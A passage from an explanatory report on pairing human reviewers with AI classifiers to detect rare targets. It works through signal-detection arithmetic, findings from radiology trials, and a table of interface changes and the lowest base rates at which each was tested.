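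Each judgement multiplies the odds by its factor. In the worked example, the factor is 18 for a flag and 8.5 for a reviewer's finding that the item is suspect.

If the reviewer and the classifier both gave detailed ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, their combined d′ would be the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, or 3.7, compared with 2.3 for the reviewer alone and 2.9 for the classifier alone. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the combination would catch 98% of violations, while the classifier alone would catch 90%.

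This gain is smaller when the reviewer and the classifier make the same mistakes. If their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, both for violations and for harmless items, the best combined d′ is 3.1, which would catch about 93% of violations at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With a correlation of about 0.8, the reviewer would add nothing. The organisation would therefore have to estimate the weights from audited items and update them as the classifier and the stream of items changed.

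These figures also depend on a person reading every item, which few platforms could afford. If people read only flagged items, the combination can still sort those items better, but it cannot catch violations the classifier missed.

The ScreenTrustCAD trial used a similar arrangement, except that radiologists discussed the separate readings instead of combining them with a formula. A formula would give every judgement a fixed weight, but it could not account for something new that a radiologist noticed during the discussion.

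Combining several people's answers can also help. In the first part of the prostate study by Chen and colleagues, a majority vote of the eight radiologists without AI was right for 68% of patients, compared with 63% for the average radiologist. A majority vote of their answers after they had seen the AI's predictions was right for 73%, compared with 69% for the AI alone. In the second part, the vote did no better than the AI (75% compared with 76%). The answers given with AI were not independent, since all eight radiologists had seen the same predictions, and few organisations could pay eight experts to review each case.

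### Which changes have been tested on rare targets?

For each change described above, the table lists the lowest base rate in its tests, before any planted targets were added. Where nobody measured a side effect directly, the third column gives the likely one.

| Change | Error it may reduce | Error it may increase | Lowest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More targets among items with feedback | Missed targets | False alarms | 20% |
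| Planted targets or bursts of them | Missed targets | False alarms | 2% |
| Accuracy summary, with the AI shown first | Rejected correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | 32% |
| Flags before the first judgement | Dismissed correct flags | Upheld wrong flags | 46% |
| Strong warnings | Upheld wrong flags | Dismissed correct flags | 10% |
| No message on unflagged items | Overlooked unflagged targets | None found | 10% |
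| Soft highlighting | Slow searches | Overlooked pale targets | Targets in every display |
| Broad bands instead of exact scores | Misjudged flags | Overlooked targets in low bands | 35% |
| Automating confident cases | Overruled correct AI decisions | Unnoticed AI mistakes | 35% |
| Separate readings followed by discussion | Targets missed by one reader | Extra cases to discuss | About 0.5% |

Only the last arrangement was tested at a base rate as low as the one in the worked example, and that test was in breast screening. Such low rates are impractical in a laboratory because an experiment with 100 targets needs 200 items at a base rate of 50% but 20,000 at 0.5%. A large platform or bank already handles that many items, so it could randomly assign reviewers to two versions of the same queue and compare their hit and false-alarm rates on audited items.
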